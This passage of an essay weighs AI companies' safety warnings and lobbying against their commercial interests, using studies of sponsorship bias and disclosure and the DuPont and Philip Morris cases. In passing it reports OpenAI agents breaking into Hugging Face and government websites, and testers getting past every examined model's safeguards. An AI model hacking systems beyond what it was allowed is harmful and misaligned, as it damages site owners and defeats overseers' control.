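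However, much of what the companies say isn't cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, and treats them as the ends of a continuum. A forecast of superintelligence is close to cheap talk, while a published test that other laboratories can repeat is close to verifiable disclosure. The listener's main worry about such a test should be that the company withheld others. A risk warning in a share prospectus falls between the two ends, because investors can sue over a false statement but can't inspect the model.

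### Honest people with an interest

A speaker can mislead without lying. People who have staked their careers on a technology may honestly overrate its power, and people who already expected AI to change the world are more likely to have joined an AI company. Even a company that is certainly sincere might be excitable, warning with probability 0.95 if the danger is serious and 0.5 if it isn't. Its warning would raise a listener's estimate of the chance of serious danger from 30% to only 45%, hardly more than would a warning that required no sacrifice from a company with a 50% chance of being strategic.

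Making sacrifices for a warning doesn't show that the warning is correct, because people who are honestly mistaken will also make sacrifices to be heard. Anthropic's strict biology filters are evidence that it believes what it says about biological weapons, but they don't show that it is right.

The best evidence of how interest affects expert judgement comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts more than 8,000 underlying trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if half of the other studies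 found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The ratio for harms, 1.37, shows very little because it came from only four papers and its interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks of method, and the sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83). Cochrane infers an industry bias that the standard checks don't detect. Companies may also pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to expect will work, which would explain part of the difference without any bias.

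The pattern also appears in more recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Since the rate was high even with mixed funding, many of the favourable results in the most cited trials must have some other cause.

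*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports an exception. In animal experiments on statins, the cholesterol drugs, researchers without industry money measured larger benefits. Yet 18 of 19 sponsored studies had conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, although that difference could be due to chance. The sponsored estimates may be smaller because a company needs to know whether a drug works before deciding to pay for human trials. An AI company likewise needs accurate tests of its own models, which is a reason to trust its measurements more than the announcement that goes with them.

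These figures don't apply straightforwardly to AI, because a drug company wants people to think its product is effective and safe, while Anthropic warns that its product is powerful and unsafe. If AI companies behaved like drug companies, we would expect them to exaggerate what their models can do and understate the harm. A claim that a model could help someone make a weapon plays up the model's abilities, but it doesn't understate the harm.

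### What listeners do with a speaker's interest

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether people listen more to someone who argues against his own interest. School students read a statement by either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal had almost no influence when he argued for less power, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more. Rozenberg Quarterly's textbook chapter *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* still uses the criminal to illustrate how people come to trust a speaker who has nothing to gain.

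Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked for the reason in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Wood describes the experiment in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). Participants read about a company polluting a river in a small western town. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that he had earlier ties to environmental groups or to industry. Others learned that he was speaking to the company's workers, or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

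The speaker was more persuasive when his speech went against his background or his audience's views. Participants thought him sincere but biased when the speech suited his background, and insincere when it suited his audience, and they discounted what he said in both cases. The first case resembles a company that is sincere but too easily alarmed, and the second resembles one that issues warnings strategically.

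Wood then ran a follow-up in which 288 women students read interviews with a male student. In most versions, he spoke strongly for or against freedom of speech before giving his view on restricting pornography on campus. Readers thought him less biased and more objective when his view on pornography was unexpected. But the effect on their own opinions was weak, and the thesis is inconsistent about its direction. The expected view was more persuasive according to the results section, but less persuasive according to the discussion. So although the follow-up is decent evidence about how people judge a speaker, it is poor evidence about what they go on to believe.

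Worryingly, readers remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his view surprised them. Wood thinks they had decided he was unbiased and so felt less need to attend to what he said. When an executive tells the public that his own product is dangerous, people might listen just as uncritically, at least if they haven't thought about how a safety rule could help him. People who have heard of regulatory capture will see the same executive as speaking in his own interest. Even then, he may lose little of his persuasiveness. Wood cites an experiment by Koeske and Crano (1968) in which a speaker who took the expected side was as persuasive as one listeners knew nothing about.

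Telling listeners about the interest seems a natural solution. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed how much money was in several jars of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got advice from another student who had looked at the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Only some of the guessers whose advisers gained from high guesses were told about that interest.

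| Adviser's interest | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6, compared with $3.35 for those who didn't know. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, which more than offset the extra discount, so the guesses were higher and the guessers earned less. Perhaps the advisers felt free to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, or expected a discount and allowed for it.

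Cain and his colleagues reported similar effects in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). But Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found no such harm in the experiment they reported in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013). So disclosure doesn't always backfire, but a listener shouldn't rely on it to correct for bias. Amodei's statement that a reputation for responsibility helps Anthropic to recruit is honest and useful to know, but it doesn't show how much to discount his warning.

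### The same discount for the other side

Not everyone in the industry is warning about AI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, took a phone call from Trump onstage at a conference and agreed with him that there had been too much alarm about AI. Huang added that companies can choose their own pace, the Los Angeles Times reports. Nvidia makes the chips that other companies use to train their models, so a law that slowed training could cost it a great deal. Meta gives away models that a strict law might stop it from publishing. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups and has campaigned against state AI laws. In 2025 it helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in initial pledges. OpenAI's Brockman also helped pay for the fund's campaign against AI rules, although he has signed a memo asking for such rules.

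The listener can treat their reassurance the same way she treated the warnings. Suppose a sincere company says that the danger is exaggerated with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't, while a strategic opponent of regulation always says so. If she were sure that Huang was sincere, her estimate should fall from 30% to about 5%. If she thought he was equally likely to be sincere or strategic, it should fall only to 20%. If she also heard an equally suspect warning from Amodei, based on separate evidence, her estimate would return to 30%.

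A warning is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest. If Nvidia's Jensen Huang asked for slower training, that would be far better evidence of danger than the same request from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, because it is hard to see how Nvidia would profit.

Tran and colleagues cite a study by Hemmerich and others of comments on American tobacco rules, which found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on studies without peer review and on authors with conflicts of interest. That evidence is about tobacco rather than AI, and Tran's own comparison was between kinds of organisation, not between supporters and opponents. Arguments against AI regulation also deserve the same treatment as Amodei's. The strength of Sacks's point about fixed costs depends on the arithmetic behind it, not on his investments.

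### Sources with less at stake

A listener who ignored everything the companies said, for or against, could still turn to people with less money at stake. Their views add more if they reached them separately. Suppose a listener is 30% confident that the warning is true, and two sources each give a warning with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the sources rely on separate evidence, hearing both should raise her confidence to 63%. If the second is only repeating the first, it should rise to just 46%.

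The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the broadest of these sources. More than 100 experts worked on its second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. It notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices to make biological weapons. Independent experts thought this worth reporting, but the tests belonged to the companies, so it only partly counts as separate evidence. The report was more cautious about a loss of human control. It held that AI systems did not yet have the abilities this would take, and that experts disagreed about how likely it was. (That was some months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.)

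The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, it found that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Its testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. This bad news is more credible because the institute sells no models and probably has a political interest in reassurance, since the British government wants AI companies to invest in the country. But the institute depends on the companies for early access to models, and Andrew Strait, who recently left the institute, told the Los Angeles Times that there are no universal standards for testing the safety of AI.

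These sources support the claims that models can do dangerous things and that their safeguards fail. They offer much less support for the claim that AI could end human control, because on that question even the independent experts are mostly forecasting.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. He distrusts the companies' warnings but still thinks the danger from AI is real. He thinks all their talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to do something about it. Listeners can't dismiss him as a mouthpiece for Anthropic or OpenAI, but he now leads an AI safety advocacy group, so he has a cause to promote.

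Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a post that accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Townhall disputes his independence. He had been at Anthropic for four months at most, and in 2022 he took a scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of the early Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz. The first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, another Anthropic investor. The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before he posted.

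Townhall columnist Erick Erickson says that Anthropic's own Claude wrote nearly all of this and called it a well-orchestrated campaign for regulatory capture. A chatbot asked to build a case for a suspicion will usually build one. Claude's text therefore shouldn't count as a confession, and its facts need checking like any others. At least one seems to be wrong. The column says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the leader and Moskovitz as one of several other investors.

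If the rest is accurate, some of it matters. Someone who took money from a safety-minded foundation in 2022 was probably worried about AI before he joined Anthropic, so his alarm is weaker evidence of what he saw there. Four months also isn't long to see much. The planned publicity shows only that he wanted people to hear him. The column's figure that 76% of a sample of accounts reposting him were foreign shows even less, since most X users live outside the United States.

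A single resignation is also weak evidence about the danger. If one employee in a thousand would become convinced of catastrophe whatever the evidence, a company with 4,000 staff would have about four such people, and newspapers would report on them but not on the 3,996 who stayed. Coxon's lost equity is good evidence that he was sincere, but more departures, or an account of test results that others could confirm, would be better evidence that he was right.

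Sacks makes a similar complaint about METR, the nonprofit that Amodei suggested as an evaluator. He wrote that people should stop pretending it is independent when it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR's links to donors who fear AI might lead it to overstate what models can do, and its warnings would then be weaker evidence of danger. If its links to Anthropic led it to go easy on the company's models, it would be a poor auditor but not an alarmist one. Because these biases would have opposite effects on METR's findings, a critic has to say which one he means.

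METR's published work gives some reason to trust its evidence. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools. Newer tools may well do better, but an organisation that wanted to make AI look powerful could have withheld that result. Ties to the industry also don't always stop evaluators from reporting problems. Transluce, a laboratory that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. Its head of governance is Stosz, the former federal official who complained that the companies were choosing their own evaluators. He told the Associated Press that many evaluators want to work inside the laboratories, but that it is unclear whether the companies will let them do so and remain independent.

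## Whether good advocacy is worth less when the advocate profits

Suppose the senator has concluded from sources she trusts that the danger is real. She still has to vote on a particular bill, and some of the companies that asked for it will profit if it passes. If the bill would prevent deaths at a reasonable cost, it isn't obvious why their profit should matter to her.

### The rescuer who hopes to be paid

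In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill wrote that someone who saves a drowning person does right "whether his motive be duty, or the hope of being paid for his trouble". We may think less of a rescuer who hoped to be paid, but nobody should wish that the rescuer had let the person drown.

The clergyman John Llewelyn Davies objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him, and Davies argued that this rescue surely isn't right. Mill agreed, but he thought the tyrant differed from the paid rescuer in his *intention*, meaning what he sets out to do, because the tyrant pulls the man out as the first step in torturing him. Mill held that a motive doesn't affect whether an act is right if it doesn't change the act itself.

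The same distinction applies to lobbying. If a company asks for independent audits because customers like audited products, it has a commercial motive for a good request. But if it plans to fill the auditing body with its friends, it is asking for audits in name only. A critic who can show this has found a fault in the plan and doesn't need to accuse the company of greed.

T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), although he rejects Mill's utilitarianism. He distinguishes an act's permissibility from its *meaning*, the significance that the agent's reasons give it for other people. Suppose a man brings soup to a neighbour who is recovering from an operation, and she later learns that he wanted to see her house because he hopes to buy it. Bringing the soup was permissible and did her good, but she now has reason to reconsider whether he is a friend. Scanlon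 believes that people often mistake a fact about meaning for a fact about permissibility. He makes some exceptions, such as feigned friendship, where it can be wrong to let somebody rely on a motive that one doesn't have.

If Anthropic supported a good law purely for money, employees who had turned down better-paid jobs to work there could fairly feel used. The motive would change what Anthropic's support meant, but it would not give a senator a reason to vote against the law.

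A reader may have reason to examine a proposal more carefully when its advocate would profit from it. A rescuer who wants payment will swim to the yacht before the raft, and he may turn back if he learns that the swimmer has no money. Similarly, a company that wants profit will probably ask for profitable rules, leave out those that would cost it most, and lose interest when a rule stops being profitable. Scanlon accepts that motives can matter indirectly, as a guide to what someone will do next.

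After Amodei's September essay, President Trump asked whether any industry's leaders had ever requested rules that would ruin their own companies, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* recounts. An example would be hard to find, but large companies have sometimes asked for limits on their own products, and in two well-documented cases we can compare what they wanted with what the public got.

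### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals once used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol sprays. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile, the company argued against restrictions and warned that they would harm the American economy.

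In September 1986, DuPont changed sides and supported international limits on CFCs. British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica the year before, and DuPont's own scientists had found that growing production would thin the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. The company also had a commercial reason. CFCs weren't very profitable, since their price hadn't risen in real terms for more than a decade, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few customers would pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed a law to create a market for the substitutes.

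Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They tightened it in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. A United Nations scientific assessment in 2022 found that the world had phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty covers. It projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

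DuPont's profit motive is a good guide to the details of what it wanted. The company preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) explains that the 1987 treaty didn't cover HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do. DuPont expanded its production of them, and an industry alliance warned governments not to phase them out too quickly. Producers also developed HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate, and governments didn't agree to cut those until 2016. Someone who considered DuPont's interests in 1987 would have been right to examine the substitutes closely and still support the treaty.

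Historians differ over how much profit explains DuPont's conduct. The Greenpeace pamphlet *Du Pont* claims that the company had always planned to control the market for replacements. This is hard to reconcile with its research spending. Falkner reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, but according to Maxwell and Briscoe it withdrew the funding in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely. The pamphlet itself quotes a March 1988 letter in which DuPont wrote that the science "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". A company in a hurry to replace CFCs should have welcomed such reductions. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

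Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's change in 1986 to economic interest, the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of American rules. They note that some observers suspected expiring patents had influenced the company, which DuPont officials denied. Smith (1998), who analysed the ethics of DuPont's strategy, concludes that the company put shareholders first throughout, though its reasoning also changed with the facts. These scholars broadly agree that profit mattered, but allow that the science may have mattered too. DuPont may have resembled Dunmore, whose directors had two sufficient motives, and the ozone layer is recovering whatever the company's motives were.

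### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, is a harder case for anyone who thinks motives don't matter. In the 1990s, it joined other tobacco companies in a lawsuit to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes, and they won in the Supreme Court in March 2000. Around the same time, Philip Morris began saying it would accept FDA regulation under a new law. It supported the bill that became the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Obama signed on 22 June 2009. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the main American cancer and heart charities also supported the bill.

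Philip Morris sold about half the cigarettes in the United States. Its competitors Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Limits on advertising make it harder for a smaller brand to win smokers from a famous one. The law also let products already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market but required FDA clearance for newer ones. These provisions raised rivals' costs in the way Salop and Scheffman described. Marlboro had roughly two-fifths of the market in 2009 and still did ten years later, though its lead might have lasted without the law.

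The US Tobacco Control Act of 2009 did some good. It banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes, stopped companies from calling them "light" or "mild", and gave the FDA the power to set standards for what goes into them. About 20.6% of American adults smoked in 2009 and 11.6% in 2022. But smoking had been falling for decades, Congress had sharply raised the federal cigarette tax a few months before the law passed, and many smokers later switched to vaping, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the law caused.

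The Tobacco Control Act leaves out what a cigarette company would have wanted left out. It bars the FDA from banning cigarettes or requiring their nicotine to be cut to zero. Congress exempted menthol from the ban on flavours and left the decision on banning it to the FDA, which proposed a menthol ban in 2022 but withdrew it in January 2025. Philip Morris also became less friendly to the FDA once the agency regulated it. In 2015, it sued the FDA with Reynolds and Lorillard over the agency's claim that it could review changes to cigarette labels.

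Philip Morris's motives are less disputed than DuPont's. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied the company's internal documents for *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005) and found that it wanted to repair a reputation that was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. It also hoped regulation would help it in court. People who agreed about these motives still disagreed about the bill. Michael Siegel, a tobacco researcher at Boston University, opposed it as a gift to Philip Morris, while the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids thought it would save lives despite the company's reasons for wanting it. Further proof of greed wouldn't have settled their disagreement, which was about what the law would do.

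The two companies wanted different things because they expected to make money in different ways. DuPont hoped to sell a replacement for the harmful product, so its profits would grow as the harm shrank. Philip Morris needed people to keep smoking. An AI company could be in either position. A company that sells models with better safeguards is like DuPont if a law makes customers switch to those models. If a law officially approves models that remain dangerous, a company that sells them is more like Philip Morris. The same bill can contain both kinds of clause.

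### When people prefer plain selfishness

Many people go beyond scrutinizing profitable good works and mock or harshly judge the people who do them. Hot Air reproduces a joke that renames Amodei's essay "We Must Regulate My Competition". In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) found that people can judge someone who does good for selfish reasons more harshly than someone who is merely selfish.

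In their first experiment, 162 adults read about a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace because he wants to go out with her. For some readers she worked at a homeless shelter, and for others at a coffee shop. He did a good job in both stories. On a nine-point scale of morality, readers gave him 4.75 at the shelter and 5.62 at the coffee shop. They also didn't think his work at the shelter did significantly more good. But a third group, who read both stories, rated him about equally moral in each and rated his work at the shelter more beneficial, 6.46 to 4.90.

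The second experiment tested whether people would act on this dislike. Participants imagined running a fundraising drive, either for a charity or for a corporation, and chose between two promoters. Daniel took 5% of what he raised, while the other promoter charged a flat $10,000. In one choice, the organisation would receive $1.1 million with Daniel, who would earn $55,000, or $1 million with the other promoter. On average, participants were willing to give up about $173,000 to avoid hiring Daniel when raising money for a charity, and about $59,000 when raising it for a corporation.

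Newman and Cain think that when someone profits from charity, people imagine him giving selflessly, and he looks worse by comparison. It doesn't occur to them that someone who is simply selfish could have given anything. The third experiment tested this with a shop owner called Mulberry, who spent millions on either a charitable donation or advertising, in both cases to attract customers. Readers judged him more harshly for donating, but the result reversed among those who were reminded that he could have spent the money the other way. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated the experiment with 501 Americans, roughly representative by age, sex and ethnicity, and found the same reversal.

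| How readers rated Mulberry (1 to 9) | Newman and Cain | Alcala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Donated to charity | 5.70 | 5.28 |
| Bought advertising | 6.34 | 6.76 |
| Donated, with reminder | 6.53 | 6.56 |
| Bought advertising, with reminder | 5.49 | 5.58 |

The original difference between charity and advertising was borderline (p = 0.052), but the replication found a gap more than twice as large. Alcala and colleagues also repeated the hiring experiment and got a similar result. They excluded 149 people for failing a comprehension check or giving inconsistent answers. With those people included, participants still thought less of Daniel when he worked for the charity.

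Newman and Cain's last experiment used a real company, the clothing chain Gap, which had pledged half the profits from certain products to fighting disease. Readers who were told only about the donation rated Gap's morality at 7.12. Those who were also told that Gap kept the other half rated it at 5.93, about the same as people who had read nothing about the campaign (5.86). They liked Gap less than the people who had read nothing did, but a further reminder that Gap needn't have donated anything brought the ratings back up.

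In 2016, Newman and Tamar Makov extended this work to companies' environmental campaigns. Collins's *Environmentally Conscious Advertising Can Backfire* describes an experiment in which 463 people saw either an ordinary advertisement for the clothing company Patagonia or one that read "Don't buy this jacket". They also read an invented news article about what the company had gained. Patagonia's average rating was 5.4 out of 9 when the plea to buy less came with news of higher profits, and between 6 and 6.3 in the other conditions, including when the plea came with news of a better reputation.

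### Whether the reaction is a mistake

As a judgement about value, ranking self-interested help below no help is a mistake. A shelter that gets a good volunteer is better off than one that doesn't, and the people who read both stories could see this. The hiring choices are harder to excuse. Someone who turns down Daniel in the example above costs the charity $100,000 to stop him from earning an extra $45,000. Newman and Cain cite Dan Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years but collapsed after an outcry over his earnings of nearly $400,000 a year. He later said that one annual event went from raising $71 million to raising $11 million.

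The reaction is easier to defend as a judgement about the person, because people may be objecting to a pretence. Readers in Alcala and colleagues' study rated Mulberry's deceptiveness at 5.06 when he donated for publicity and 3.36 when he advertised. *The role of deception in stimulating negative evaluations* reports five studies that suggest a similar explanation for Makov and Newman's findings, namely that people rate a company lower when its actions differ from what its stated environmental policy implies. An advertisement telling people not to buy a jacket could easily look like such a case when it comes from a company that profits from selling the jacket.

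Hafenbrädl tested this idea directly in *Social Rewards Protection Theory* (2026). He argues that people reserve praise and trust for those who make a sacrifice, and treat anyone who gets these rewards without sacrificing as a kind of cheat. He repeated the story of the volunteer with 798 Americans and got the original result, with the man rated 4.63 at the shelter and 5.33 at the coffee shop. In a new version, the man tells the woman at his interview that he is only there because he wants to date her. The ratings were then 5.07 and 5.09, so the penalty for doing good disappeared.

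If Hafenbrädl is right, a company can avoid much of the resentment by being open about what it stands to gain. Amodei partly does this when he says that safety practices attract recruits. But in the experiment with jars of coins, advisers who disclosed their interest gave worse advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. So a company can become more open about its motives without its figures becoming any more reliable.

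None of these experiments involved a safety law, and most participants spent only a few minutes on a short story about a stranger. The results are still a reason to be wary of judging AI companies by instinct. People naturally compare Anthropic with an imaginary laboratory that gives the same warnings and makes no money. That comparison might be fair when deciding how much to admire Anthropic, but a senator deciding whether to support a clause Anthropic wants should compare the law with and without that clause.

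### Making safety pay

Amodei's "race to the top" is meant to use commercial self-interest to improve safety, by getting competitors to copy the safety practices that win recruits and customers. As Mowshowitz's article on the second essay makes clear, the term doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. If the strategy works, companies will adopt safer practices even if their executives' motives don't improve.

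The plan has advantages. A practice that wins customers is likely to survive a change of chief executive, whereas good intentions may leave with the person who has them. The plan can also influence companies whose directors don't care about safety. Recruits are especially useful here because they can care about strangers. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it gains very little from a filter that stops someone else from making a virus. An engineer with two job offers might choose between them based on that filter.

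There is some evidence that competitors copy safety commitments, though they could also copy a retreat from them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also been asking companies for such policies, so recruits can't take all the credit. More recently, Altman matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment, but says that neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect.

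Companies also copy each other's weaker standards. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to stop. A company that adopts safety practices to match its competitors has little reason to keep them when those competitors drop theirs.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic can lead the race to the top only by also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race as well. He thinks this is not worth it if the standard at the "top" is still far too low. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, which Amodei apparently accepts. He also worries, to a lesser extent, that job candidates may praise Anthropic's safety practices to fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts people.

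An earlier race to the top began in 1975, when Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols and other large consumer companies followed. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, this put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and did so faster than legislation. Shoppers could see what was in a spray can, and cheap alternatives existed. But by the mid-1980s, growing sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the decline in aerosols. It took a treaty to change these parts of the industry, which shoppers didn't notice.

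Oil companies' climate pledges are a less encouraging precedent. The New Republic recalls that several companies announced their "collective support" for an effective climate agreement before the 2015 Paris talks, and that in 2021 some European producers published fairly plausible plans to reduce oil and gas production. The magazine attributes those plans partly to fear that governments would force the change. Governments didn't, and the companies have since abandoned most of the plans, as one would expect if a company's good behaviour depends on its prospects. The magazine admits that the parallel with AI isn't exact, because Amodei and Altman have been among the loudest in warning about their own products.

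Amodei doesn't claim that the race to the top is enough. In his second essay, he says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution". If companies keep up a practice because it attracts recruits and customers, as in his strategy, the practice needs a law behind it in case those people lose interest. The race can still help to produce that law, since it is easier to require something of every company once one has shown that it can be done.

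### Which harms get attention

A company can turn a debate to its advantage without saying anything false, by talking about some dangers and not others. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes this complaint about the attention given to extinction over the use of AI in war. The Los Angeles Times article that quotes her also mentions mass surveillance, hacking and the environmental effects of data centres, and reports her view that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing potential threats than these problems.

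Companies are comfortable debating superintelligence because it loses them no sales today, whereas a debate about targeting software or water use could lose them a contract or a building permit. The New Republic argues that companies have a business reason to avoid discussing anything between utopia and extinction, including scams against elderly people, children who never learn to think for themselves, and the automation of war. These harms are serious, but they make AI look like any other product with faults.

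The complaint fits Amodei's November proposals better than his earlier writing. The New Republic itself notes that his June framework asked for protection for workers and limits on the use of AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. His September essay used the attack on Hugging Face as a central example, so he was not hiding the hacking. By November, his proposals were narrower. In Hot Air's summary of the five principles, mandatory testing covers biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national-security risks. A bill about frontier models need not address every harm from AI, but the missing subjects are mostly the ones Shoker would have expected to be dropped.

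Talk of catastrophe may not make people care less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. They remained more concerned about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

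That is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislatures. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a committee with time for only one AI bill before an election has to choose. If the companies write the first draft, their choice of subject may decide what the committee discusses. The remedy is to ask people with other interests, such as soldiers, teachers or those who live near data centres, what is missing. It would be a poor remedy to reject a sound rule on biological weapons because the company that proposed it prefers not to talk about drones.

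Shoker's argument also applies to the companies' opponents. Someone who invests in startups will notice the cost of compliance before the harm from an accident, and may talk mostly about China.

### Judging each clause

Alberto, a critic of the September essay, takes Amodei's worries at face value because he doesn't need to reject them to find weaknesses in the proposal. Albergotti, the Semafor editor, also thinks that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". The senator can't decide how to vote from either conclusion, because she could find some of Amodei's clauses weak and others good whether she believes he is sincere or suspects him of greed.

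Mowshowitz supports the requirement to assess a model's risks before training it, and wants independent auditors to check the assessments. He worries that an unwilling company could write a report that satisfies the law and reveals very little. That problem would exist whatever the drafter's motives, and the solution is to specify what a report must contain and who can reject it. The proposer's commercial interest matters more in the clause on embedded evaluators, so a public agency should choose the evaluators.

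The speed limit raises a different problem, which is verification. The New Indian Express points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries couldn't reliably detect underground tests. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. This is a strong objection to an international speed limit that relies on distant observation, but a weaker one to Amodei's domestic waiting period, because evaluators inside the company could see what its computers were doing if they had the access he promises.

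Reading a bill clause by clause makes it easy to overlook a missing clause. Each provision of the 2009 tobacco law might have seemed reasonable to someone who never asked why menthol was absent. Clauses also depend on each other. A high threshold for blocking a model does less damage if states can act on their own than if the same bill takes that power away, as critics feared Anthropic's October draft would. So the senator needs to read the bill as a whole after she has read its parts, and knowing who profits helps her decide where to look.

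The senator could also ask each company which clauses it would still support if Congress removed its favorites. Philip Morris sued in 2015, six years too late to inform the vote on the tobacco law. If a company has to answer before the vote, she either gets a commitment she can hold it to or learns which parts of the bill it wanted all along.
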